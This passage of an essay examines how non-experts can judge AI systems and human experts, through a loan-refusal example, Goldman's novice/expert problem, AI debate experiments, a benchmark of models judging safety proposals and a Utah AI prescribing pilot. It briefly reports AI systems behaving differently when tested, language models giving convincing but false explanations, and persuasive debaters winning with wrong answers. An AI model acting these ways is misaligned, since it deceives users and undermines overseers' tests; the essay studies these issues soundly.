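But the bank writes the letter and can leave out objections. If it asked three independent experts and mentioned only one who approved, it could cite an approving expert for 78% of unsound refusals and nearly all sound ones. Her confidence should then be only about 0.92.

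The calculation doesn't end the regress, because somebody has to supply the figures. If the bank supplies them, she has to trust the bank again. The figures may also be far too optimistic. In one of the medical studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, clinicians accepted 86% of the wrong predictions. If the bank's expert approved unsound refusals at that rate, approval would raise her confidence only from 0.90 to 0.909. The calculation also assumes that careless experts are no more common at banks that make bad decisions, which is doubtful when the same managers are responsible for both the experts and the decisions.

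### Does AI add anything to ordinary dependence on experts?

People depend on structural engineers and tax lawyers in much the same way. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argued in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023) that opaque AI adds a new difficulty. Scientists have to trust one another, and in her view this trust is reasonable only if someone can answer for the choices behind a result. Scientists who sort thousands of images by hand can describe their criteria if a colleague asks. If they let an opaque AI sort the images, they can't say what its criteria were or guarantee that they were acceptable. The AI can't take responsibility for its work either, so in Koskinen's view nobody can answer for it, and colleagues can't trust it in the way they trust a person.

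Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that by this standard nobody could trust scientists either, because human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan can point to the plaques, describe years of training and cite a record of accurate diagnoses. These reasons don't reveal everything that led to the diagnosis, and something irrelevant may have influenced it unconsciously. Peters argues that if we accept such reasons from a neuroradiologist, we can accept similar ones for an AI's output, such as the features the model relied on, how its developers trained it and how accurate it has been.

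Peters doesn't think accuracy is enough. Developers should also have experts validate the model, design it together with scientists, monitor it, and provide sufficiently faithful explanations. They can test those explanations by comparing several methods, masking the highlighted features, or adding noise to the input. Some uncertainty will remain, as it does in all empirical science. Peters therefore suggests that trust comes in degrees, and that AI-based research may deserve somewhat less of it than purely human research.

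Peters is right that we can't demand complete transparency from an AI when we accept much less from people. But the tests are too weak to support this reply. Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods often disagree, and methods that agree may share an error. People also have long experience of how radiologists go wrong, but a model can go wrong in ways no radiologist would, like the one in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment that looked at patients' bones when diagnosing their lungs. The difference between people and AI seems to be one of degree, but for now it is large.

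Peters also objects that, on Koskinen's view, developers could cite their systems' opacity as a reason not to answer for them. Koskinen replies that developers are still morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building tools that they can't answer for. The bank might therefore be liable for a refusal that nobody there can explain. That could help the applicant get compensation, but she still wouldn't know whether the refusal was sound.

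*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes a more practical difference. Human experts who are out of their depth often hesitate, contradict themselves or depart from the accepted methods of their field. An AI that only returns a score shows none of these signs, and its good overall record may lead people to assume that it has already considered whatever they themselves know. Language models do express doubt and give reasons, but what they write may not reflect how they reached the answer.

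Some philosophers think that if an authority is reliably better than you at answering some kind of question, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict, because adding your weaker judgement would only make you less accurate. Lange rejects this for AI and would treat its output as one reason among others. Users would normally defer to a reliable system, but not in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which people have validated the system.
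- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user knows something that the system probably didn't consider.

The applicant can recognise only the last of these by herself. If the bank recorded her income wrongly, she knows this, but the model doesn't have that information. For her to recognise the others, someone else would have to tell her about the system's validation, its errors or a rival's reliability, and she would then have to decide whether to trust that person.

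### When explanation takes too long

The applicant would need to rely less on trust if the bank's expert could explain the refusal to her. But in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) use a mathematical model to argue that explanation may be impossible even when both people are honest, rational and eager to understand each other.

In the model, each person's knowledge is a network of concepts. To explain something new, the expert has to find a concept that the listener already has and build a path from it to the new idea. An expert explaining a loan refusal might start with gradient descent (a method for training models) and feature importance scores, when it would have been better to start with the factors that lenders have always considered. The expert doesn't know which concepts they share and has to try them one at a time. If the expert has N concepts,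 including the one that needs explaining, and the listener shares K of them, then:

average number of attempts = N ÷ (K + 1)

With 1,000 concepts, the expert needs 10 attempts on average if the listener shares 99 of them, 100 attempts if the listener shares nine, and 500 if the listener shares only one.

It can also be rational to give up early, because each failure suggests that the expert and the applicant share fewer concepts than they had hoped. Suppose the expert has 100 concepts to try, and the applicant thinks it equally likely that she shares 20 of them or none. The first attempt has a 10% chance of success. After ten failures, the probability that she shares any of them falls from 50% to about 9%, and the next attempt has only a 2% chance of success. If each attempt takes effort, she may sensibly stop, even though the next one might work.

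The model assumes that listeners will accept any path, however long, which makes explanation easier than it is in practice. But it also assumes that the expert tries concepts in no particular order, which makes explanation harder, since a good teacher would begin by asking what the listener already knows. So the model shows that explanation can fail between honest people, but not how often it does. The mathematics is not specific to AI, although Truong and colleagues expect the search to be harder when the explainer is an AI, because it represents knowledge differently.

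Truong and colleagues see trust as an inferior substitute for explanation. Someone who believes a conclusion without understanding it can't adapt it to new circumstances or pass it on effectively. The applicant might accept that the refusal was sound, for example, and still not know whether to apply again after a pay rise. They also warn that language models can give convincing but false explanations, and that people who come to trust a model because of them may ask it for fewer explanations in future.

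### When the interpreter is another AI

The applicant could ask a language model to explain the refusal or to judge whether it was sound. She could ask as many questions as she liked, and the model could keep trying new concepts in its explanations. But she can't assess this model either, so she is back at step 1 with a different AI. If one developer trained both models on similar data, they may also make the same mistakes.

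In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) extend Hardwig's point about depending on experts to AI systems that rely on other AI systems. They worry that human review of such systems could become obsolete. They want the systems to demonstrate their competence, but that is hard when nobody knows the correct answers.

AI companies face this problem when they use AI for safety research, where it can take years to learn whether an idea was good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for such research from poor ones. Since there were no correct answers, it compared the models' choices with those of experienced researchers.

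Claude Opus 4.6 generated 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then looked for pairs of proposals that a single researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched that researcher's preference.

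The best model, Claude Fable 5, was correct 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The lowest score among the frontier models was about 41%. With so few pairs, only Fable 5's score was distinguishable from guessing, and only narrowly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of how well AI carries out tasks on its own.

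The test measures agreement with researchers, and a model with better judgement than theirs would also sometimes disagree with them. But some of the models' behaviour is hard to defend. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' preferences by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, the models put too much weight on how well each answered it, although their instructions warned against this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

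Human experts are an unreliable standard too. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' just 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and after discussion the figure was 49%. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for judgements in which researchers were strongly confident after discussion. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. Anyone who wants to know whether an AI is a good judge of safety research therefore has to rely on experts who often disagree and so can't be trusted by default.

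AI does better at research whose results are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that AI agents significantly reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks already existed for these failures, so nobody had to trust the agents' own claims that their methods had worked.

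frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people can give tasks with an easily checked score even to an AI they don't trust. They still have to decide which scores are worth improving, and some problems, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a score at all.

The applicant could use a chatbot in the same way. She could ask it to find figures in the bank's letter that don't match her payslips, then check each one in a minute, whether or not the chatbot deserves her trust. But if she asks it whether the refusal was reasonable, she gets another opinion she can't assess.

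## How can a non-expert decide which expert to believe?

Suppose the applicant gets a second opinion from a consumer group. Its expert studies the bank's model and concludes that the model greatly overestimates the risk of lending to people who, like the applicant, have recently moved house. The bank's expert replies that the model is accurate for these people. The applicant can't settle this herself, so she has to judge the experts instead.

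Goldman calls this the novice/expert problem. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (such as qualifications), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Track records are the most promising, because novices can sometimes check them without trusting anyone. The other four usually require a novice to trust someone already. Partly for this reason, Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that philosophers should stop trying to solve the problem.

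### What makes someone an expert

According to Goldman, experts have far more true beliefs about their subject than most people, or fewer false ones, and can use what they know to answer new questions. A reputation for expertise doesn't make someone an expert, and neither does being better informed than average. If nearly everyone is badly wrong about credit models, someone who avoids one or two common mistakes is still not an expert.

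He also separates the primary questions in a field, such as whether a model predicts default well, from secondary questions about what the evidence is and what leading researchers think of it. Someone who knows all the literature but is wrong about most of the primary questions is an expert only in a weak sense. The applicant's two experts could sound equally well read even if one was an expert only in this weak sense.

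Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, describes Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician friend who immediately answers anything he asks. Max can therefore give more true answers than almost anyone, but he is not a mathematician. A reviewer who gave every loan file to a chatbot and passed on its answers would be in the same position, even if the chatbot was always right. Goldman's requirement that experts have skill may already exclude Max, but Goldman also lets experts consult outside sources, so this isn't clear. Grundmann's stricter definition requires experts to have more evidence than most people, reason from it better, and be competent as a result.

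### Judging the arguments

Much of what the two experts say will be esoteric, Goldman's word for statements that outsiders can't assess. One example is "The model is well calibrated for recent movers." Even if someone explains to the applicant that this means the predicted risks match the actual default rates, she can't find out whether they do. Other statements are exoteric, meaning she can assess them. If the consumer group's expert says the bank recorded the wrong date for her last move, she knows whether that is true.

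An expert's argument can justify a conclusion for a non-expert directly or indirectly. It does so directly if she has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion, which rarely happens when the premises require specialist knowledge. It might also do so indirectly, if she can infer from the way the experts argue which of them knows more.

Suppose the bank's expert says that recent movers have defaulted twice as often as other borrowers. The rival expert replies that this difference disappears among borrowers of the same age. The applicant can't check the claim about age, but she can see that the bank's expert has no answer to it. Goldman thinks an expert who can always rebut the other side, and whose own points go unanswered, probably knows more. He gives much less weight to speed and fluency, because a well-coached witness can imitate both.

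Both critics think he is still too generous. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to seem more convincing than real experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Grundmann adds that if the applicant counts only good objections and correct answers, she needs expertise to recognise them. The bank's expert might also have stayed silent because of a confidentiality agreement.

### What happens when two sides debate

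AI researchers face a similar problem, because they want people to be able to supervise systems that know more than they do. One proposal is to have two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a less informed judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For language model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

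Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, so persuasive skill must have helped the side with the right answer more in this experiment. However, the setting favoured the truth because debaters could quote from the story and judges could see which quotations were genuine. This gave judges some facts they could accept without trusting either side.

Debate helped less reliably on other tasks. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones. Debate always worked better than a single adviser who had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. But it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics, the results were mixed.

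Debate can also help people who start with strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judging COVID-19 claims were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs and about 5 for sceptics.

The more persuasive side sometimes wins even when it is wrong, though. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), Agarwal and Khanna had one language model give a true answer and another defend a false one. The judge, a third copy of the same model, often chose the false answer, and often with high confidence. The models were small, and each side spoke only once, so neither could expose the other's mistakes. The two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment didn't clearly protect people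 from wrong answers either.

A debate between the two credit experts would therefore help the applicant most if they had to support their claims with material she could look at, such as the entries in her own file. If they argued about statistics only they had seen, she could judge them by little more than how convincing they sounded.

### Counting experts

She could also ask how many other experts agree with each side. Suppose she at first thinks her refusal is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that two experts each approve 80% of sound decisions and 20% of unsound ones. Out of 200 refusals like hers, the first expert would approve 80 of the 100 sound ones and 20 of the 100 unsound ones, so an approval raises the probability that a refusal is sound from 50% to 80%.

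A second expert who works independently approves 64 of those 80 sound refusals and 4 of the 20 unsound ones, so a refusal that both experts approve is sound in 64 cases out of 68, or about 94%. If the second expert copies the first, both approve the same 100 refusals, and the probability that an approved refusal is sound stays at 80%.

In general:

odds after two approvals = odds before × (first expert's approval rate for sound decisions ÷ rate for unsound ones) × (second expert's approval rate for sound decisions ÷ rate for unsound ones, counting only decisions that the first approved)

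Goldman uses a formula of this kind to show that the second opinion adds nothing whenever the last ratio is 1. The second expert doesn't have to be a perfect copycat for this to happen:

| How the second expert works | Approves sound decisions that the first approved | Approves unsound decisions that the first approved | Probability that a decision with both approvals is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
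| Independently | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Copies the first expert | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Follows the first expert 60% of the time, at random | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Copies the first expert but catches half of the wrong approvals | 100% | 50% | 89% |

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose ten experts approve the refusal, but nine of them copied the tenth, and two independent experts object. If all of them are as accurate as the experts above, the ten approvals together multiply the odds that the refusal is sound by 4, and each objection divides those odds by 4. Even odds would fall to 1 to 4, so the refusal is probably unsound.

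Experts can also depend on each other without having met. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two methods of telling the sex of a chicken, each 90% reliable. One person uses the first and judges a chicken female, while millions use the second and judge it male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, the millions count for no more than the one, because anyone who knew one of their answers could have predicted all the others. Likewise, a hundred consultants who ran the same validation software on the same loan data would count as only one opinion.

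The applicant rarely knows how the experts reached their views. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman replied that people who work in the same field usually share influences, even if they haven't directly influenced each other. Levy adds that some dependence is healthy. A biologist can sensibly rely on the theory of evolution without being a specialist in it, but only a specialist would know how much reliance is normal in a particular field. Grundmann, however, thinks experts are usually independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence. That seems less likely for reviewers of a single bank's model, who probably all get their data from the bank.

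### Can a copied opinion still count?

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that the opinions of people who merely follow someone else add no evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with the example of a weather forecaster in Porto Alegre. Sensible people who know her record believe her when she predicts a cold day. They can't forecast the weather, but they may be good judges of forecasters. Their belief is therefore evidence that she is reliable, and so evidence that the day will be cold.

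The same can happen with the loan refusal. Suppose the applicant thinks the first expert is equally likely to be careful, with the 80% and 20% approval rates above, or to decide by tossing a coin. An approval then raises the probability that the refusal is sound from 50% to only 65%. A second reviewer never looks at the model but knows the first expert's reputation, and endorses 90% of approvals by careful experts and 30% of those by coin-tossers. The endorsement raises the probability to about 73%.

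Coady is right, then, that someone who does no analysis of their own can still provide evidence, but this doesn't refute Goldman's formula. In the example, the second reviewer endorses about 67% of the first expert's approvals when the refusal is sound and 47% when it is unsound, only because a larger share of the approvals of sound refusals come from careful experts. The last ratio is therefore greater than 1, as the formula requires. It would be a mistake to assume that the ratio is 1 for everyone who follows another expert's lead.

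Barnett explains that if the applicant already knows the second reviewer looked into the first expert and was satisfied, the reviewer's endorsement gives her no further evidence. She would have had the same evidence if the reviewer had fallen ill before signing it. Asking why the reviewer trusts the first expert would be more useful to her than counting the endorsement as additional support.

Coady then gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority. He also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people follow the choices of those before them instead of their own evidence. A long line of people can then end up relying on what the first few happened to believe.

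### Qualifications and interests

Goldman treats qualifications as another form of agreement, because a university or professional body awards them to people it believes have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. Qualifications therefore have the same weakness as copied opinions. If every certified reviewer learned the same flawed test for bias, their certificates would show only that they all apply it in the same way.

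Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, makes the most confident case that lay people can judge experts. She argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily do it, and uses climate change as her example. As Levy and Grundmann describe her criteria, people should consider three things:

- **Expertise.** A doctorate counts for more than a first degree, an active researcher for more than someone who only has a doctorate, and a researcher with major grants and awards for more still.
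- **Honesty and responsibility.** Warning signs include past fraud, picking only the favourable evidence, misrepresenting opponents and avoiding peer review. A responsible expert also answers criticism.
- **Consensus.** People should find out what most of the trustworthy experts believe.

This works well for climate change because thousands of scientists study the same public question and major scientific bodies publish their conclusions. It works less well for the applicant. She may be able to look up both experts' degrees, but very few people have studied this bank's model, so there is no consensus about it. She could still look for a consensus on a more general question, such as whether a certain test for bias is any good.

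Even excellent qualifications can mislead. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who allied himself with people spreading doubt about established science. Grundmann cites Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies chose to study the drugs they expected to do well. Still, a favourable report is weak evidence if its funders rarely receive an unfavourable one.

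If the bank pays its expert, the applicant has reason to be suspicious. But the consumer group may attract more donations if it finds a scandal, and Levy doubts that lay people can tell which of two interests distorts an expert's judgement more. He is right that knowing about a payment doesn't reveal its effect. The applicant could learn more by asking each side how often its expert has reached a conclusion that side didn't want. A whole profession can also share a bias. If all reviewers depend on banks for work, asking a third one won't help much.

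An expert's interests matter even more when the expert tells the applicant what to do. Bennett's *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* distinguishes believing what an expert says from doing what an expert recommends, and argues that recommendations raise difficulties of their own. The consumer group's expert may be right that the model is flawed but still give the applicant bad advice. For example, the expert might tell her to join a lawsuit that would help the group's campaign but cost her more than the loan is worth.

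### Track records

Goldman argues that a non-expert can assess an expert's past answers to questions she couldn't have answered herself, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can judge it) at another. In 2001 he gave the example of a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people could only guess then whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see for themselves. A non-expert can therefore recognize, without understanding astronomy, that somebody who keeps making such predictions correctly must have knowledge or methods that other people lack.

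The bank could settle the two experts' dispute in the same way. Suppose it lends to 1,000 recent movers whom the model would have refused. Its own expert predicts that about 200 will default within two years, and the rival predicts about 80. Two years later, anyone who sees an honest count can tell which expert was closer. Banks have a reason not to try this, since it would be expensive if their own expert was right.

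A few successes might be luck. If 1,000 people each answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, we would expect about one of them to get every answer right. But Goldman points out that many expert questions have far more than two possible answers, which makes lucky success less likely. A doctor chooses from tens of thousands of medicines, and almost all of the countless ways to try to land a spacecraft on the moon would have failed. Once lay people have identified some real experts by their successes, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

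Levy replies that most track records are harder to judge. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a bank can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. In bigger disputes, the experts may not even agree on what counts as success. For instance, people still argue about whether COVID-19 lockdowns did more good than harm. Grundmann adds that some fields, such as history and mathematics, make few predictions of this kind.

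### When everyone follows the best record

Track records can cause trouble even when everyone can see them and nobody disputes them. In a computer simulation, Huang, in *Track Records*, had imaginary scientists estimate how often a biased coin landed heads. They had six possibilities to choose from, ranging from never to always. Each of them tossed the coin once per round and then combined their own evidence with the opinions of others:

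new belief = c × (belief based on own evidence) + (1 − c) × (average belief of chosen colleagues)

Here c is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from one scientist to another. The scientists also differed in how accurately they processed evidence. Each scientist ranked their colleagues by how well those colleagues had predicted earlier tosses, then listened only to a top share of them, which ranged from 5% to half. Each prediction scored 1 minus the square of its error, so a scientist who gave heads a 30% chance scored 0.91 if the coin landed tails and 0.51 if it landed heads.

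On average over 600 runs, the scientists ended up less accurate than when they all worked alone, and the most trusted scientists were less likely to be the most accurate. Some scientists had good early records because they were lucky, and others copied their mistakes. Everyone's beliefs then became so similar that it was hard to tell the better scientists from the worse ones by their records. For example, if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who predicts 70% will on average score only 0.0004 more than someone who predicts 72%.

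Huang tried two remedies. In the first, the scientists waited for 50 tosses before they consulted the records, and their accuracy improved greatly once they started listening to each other. In the second, half of them chose their advisers at random, and accuracy improved only modestly. In practice, people often can't wait, and no scientist wants to listen to colleagues with poor records for the good of the group.

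This is a problem for a community whose members learn from each other. An applicant who only reads two experts' records doesn't make the experts less accurate. But the problem would affect her if she chose the expert other experts respect most, in a field where everyone had followed the same early success.

Some models give more optimistic results. Huang describes one by Bruner and Holman (2022), in which people gradually learn whom to consult, and the most reliable end up gathering evidence while the others listen to them. Other researchers have studied a strategy in which a novice weights each expert's advice by past success. At best, this makes the novice as accurate as the best available expert, so it helps little if all the experts are poor.

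### Should lay people stop trying?

Levy accepts that the five kinds of evidence help to distinguish good experts from bad ones, but objects that using them properly in a hard dispute takes expertise. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts judge questions outside their own field, and many consider such judgements unreliable. A virologist, for instance, usually isn't competent to decide whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its economic costs. Levy argues that if experts can't be trusted outside their own fields, lay people can't be trusted to judge whether a consensus is independent or a source of funding is corrupting.

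He also points out that people on both sides of a dispute use the same evidence. People who reject climate science, for example, often consider qualifications and funding too, but they start by trusting different institutions. In his view, the criteria let people extend the trust they already have to new experts and claims. Someone who starts by trusting the wrong sources will apply them just as carefully and become more confident in the wrong experts.

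Grundmann's own answer is that lay people should start from science as an institution. They should treat its members as experts and follow their consensus, unless they learn that the institution is working badly, for example because it suppresses dissent. This is sensible advice for anyone who already trusts science, but it doesn't answer Levy, because people mostly learn that science works well from others whom they have to trust. It also doesn't help the applicant when no consensus exists.

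Levy's argument is strongest for disputes that have lasted for years. He says that if a simple check could settle such a dispute, people would already have used it. But this doesn't apply to a new dispute about one bank's model, where perhaps nobody has yet asked whether the expert ever had access to the model. The answer might settle the dispute, and the applicant doesn't have to be a statistician to understand it.

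Levy also demands more of the evidence than the non-expert needs. She only needs to find something that is more likely if one expert is right than if the other is, not proof of which one is right. Even weak evidence can meet this standard if she knows which expert it favors. When she doesn't know, as with the competing interests of a bank and a consumer group, Levy is right that she should barely change her mind.

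Track records are the clearest exception to Levy's claim that the criteria merely extend existing trust. Someone who sees the eclipse on the predicted day can tell that the prediction was correct without trusting an astronomer. Levy concedes that some records are this easy to read, but thinks that disputes don't last when such records exist, which is a reason to create more of these records.

When people began buying from strangers, they could no longer rely on knowing the seller, so governments introduced regulations and traders formed associations that vouched for quality. Levy proposes similar arrangements to make reliable experts easier to recognise, without giving governments or companies too much power over what people believe. In lending, a regulator could require experts who vouch for a model to publish their predictions in advance and report the results. The applicant could then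 compare the two experts' past errors without following their arguments.

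## What can be checked without taking an expert's word?

A public record of predictions helps a loan applicant because anyone can count the defaults. People can also test a system on cases where they can find out the right answer. A simple program can check a mathematical proof step by step, and cryptography can show that a company ran the model it says it ran. Each check replaces some trust in experts with a procedure anyone can repeat, but someone still has to judge whether the check covers what people want to know.

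### The argument from medicine

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made a well-known case for relying on tests. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) describes his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and researchers still aren't sure why it works. Evidence that patients improved justified both treatments.

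Convincing theories have sometimes done harm. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, because in theory this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. London concludes that we should choose algorithms, like treatments, by how well they perform in careful tests.

Buijsman objects that London compares AI with a drug, when an AI that makes a diagnosis is doing a doctor's job. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it to this patient, for instance because it helped others with similar symptoms, so we should expect reasons from the AI too. Buijsman adds that the failed treatments were chosen for bad reasons, and that people have to know the reasons for a decision to discover that they are bad.

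This weakens London's argument but doesn't defeat it. A doctor could justify following a well-tested model as she justifies prescribing lithium, by pointing to its record with similar patients, but in neither case could she tell from that record whether her current patient is an exception.

Buijsman also discusses Scott Robbins, who thinks explanations are useful only to people who already know which reasons are good. Robbins argues that such people could write those reasons down as rules and wouldn't need machine learning. Buijsman replies that most of us can recognise a good driver but couldn't write down the rules of good driving.

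Some defenders of testing call it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer a system that people can understand over a more accurate one. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that preferring accurate black boxes could also be lethal, because accurate outputs help patients only if doctors interpret them properly. Researchers could settle this for a particular system by randomly assigning patients to doctors who use the black box or doctors who use the interpretable model, then comparing the patients' health. Testing the two models without doctors would not be enough, because it would not show how well doctors interpret the outputs.

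In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### What makes a process reliable

Durán and Formanek (2018) offer a more general defence of testing in *Grounds for Trust*, which is about computer simulations. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. Someone who reads a good thermometer can know the temperature without understanding thermometers. Their version, computational reliabilism, lists four sources of evidence that a computer process is reliable:

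- **Verification and validation.** The program does its calculations correctly, and its results match what happens in the world.
- **Robustness.** The results don't change much when people vary the assumptions slightly.
- **History.** Similar methods have succeeded or failed in the past.
- **Expert knowledge.** People who know the field judge that the process is sound.

The last item again requires the applicant to trust an expert, which she was trying to avoid. She could look at the other three herself only if the bank published its results, and even then an expert would have to choose which assumptions to vary and decide which earlier models were similar enough to count.

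Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied the theory to medical AI and argued that explanations lead to a regress of their own. A heat map comes from a second program, so a doctor needs some reason to think that this program describes the first one correctly. Buijsman doubts that this regress has to continue, because some explanations are correct by design. He is right about counterfactuals, which anyone with access to the model can test by rerunning it with a changed input. But he is too generous to heat maps, some of which barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues tested them by scrambling the network.

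### How tests mislead

A test shows how a system performed on particular cases, but it may perform differently on others. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on about 38,000 stays at a Michigan hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). They measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 50%. The developer had reported between 76% and 83%, but in Michigan the figure was 63%. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

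A good average can also hide bad results for a small group. Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers and the model is wrong about 20 of them, so it is 98% accurate. If 50 of the borrowers had recently moved house and the model is wrong about ten of those, it is only 80% accurate for people like the applicant. Nobody will notice this unless someone thinks to count recent movers separately.

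A test can mislead by accurately measuring the wrong thing. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes several models that researchers had trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where most survived. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but a hospital that followed the model's advice would have sent home patients who needed intensive care to survive.

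A defender of testing can reply that hospitals should use a model only for the task on which it has passed a test. That rule is sensible, but somebody has to notice that predicting deaths under normal care is a different task from deciding who needs that care. The researchers noticed because one of their models consisted of rules they could read. They then rejected the neural network, which was more accurate, because it might have learned the same pattern and others that they couldn't see.

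AI systems can also behave differently when they are being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's alignment tests. A company that runs its own tests can choose the ones its model passes. Rozario and Čevora, who think validation should replace explanation for end users, therefore want companies to share code and training data so that outsiders can validate the systems.

### The Utah prescribing pilot

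A pilot in Utah shows how much a series of successful cases can prove. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering an app that prescribes acne treatments to adults in the state. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the AI chooses from a list of preapproved treatments. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the pilot has three stages:

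1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription, and both must approve it before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a human.

To move to the next stage, the company needs written permission from the state, at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, and no serious adverse events. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews in the third.

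Suppose the physicians find no faults at all in the first 100 prescriptions. If a fraction p of the AI's prescriptions are faulty, and faults are independent, then:

chance of no faults in n cases = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 3% and n at 100, this is just under 5%. So if the true fault rate were 3% or higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing 100 good prescriptions in a row. Statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%. The same calculation for other numbers gives a handy approximation, known as the rule of three:

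highest plausible fault rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 500 cases without a fault, the limit falls to 0.6%. To get it below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000.

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every fault, which experts rarely do. If they catch only a fraction d of the faults, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × d):

| Cases in which reviewers found no fault | If they catch every fault | If they catch half | If they catch 14% |
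|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 21% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.3% |

The last column uses a study, cited in Ud Din and colleagues' review, in which clinicians accepted 86% of the wrong predictions. A second physician helps if the two miss different faults. Two reviewers who each independently catch half the faults together catch three quarters, which lowers the limit after 100 cases from 6% to 4%. If they trained together and overlook the same things, the limit stays at 6%.

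The pilot's standard is 95% agreement, so physicians could disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions and the AI would still meet it. The true rate of disagreement could then plausibly be as high as 10%. Two good dermatologists may prefer different creams, so a disagreement doesn't always mean the AI made a mistake. Agreement doesn't prove that a prescription was right either, especially if the physician saw the AI's choice first. The same caution applies to the company's claim, reported in ASCO AI in Oncology, that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases.

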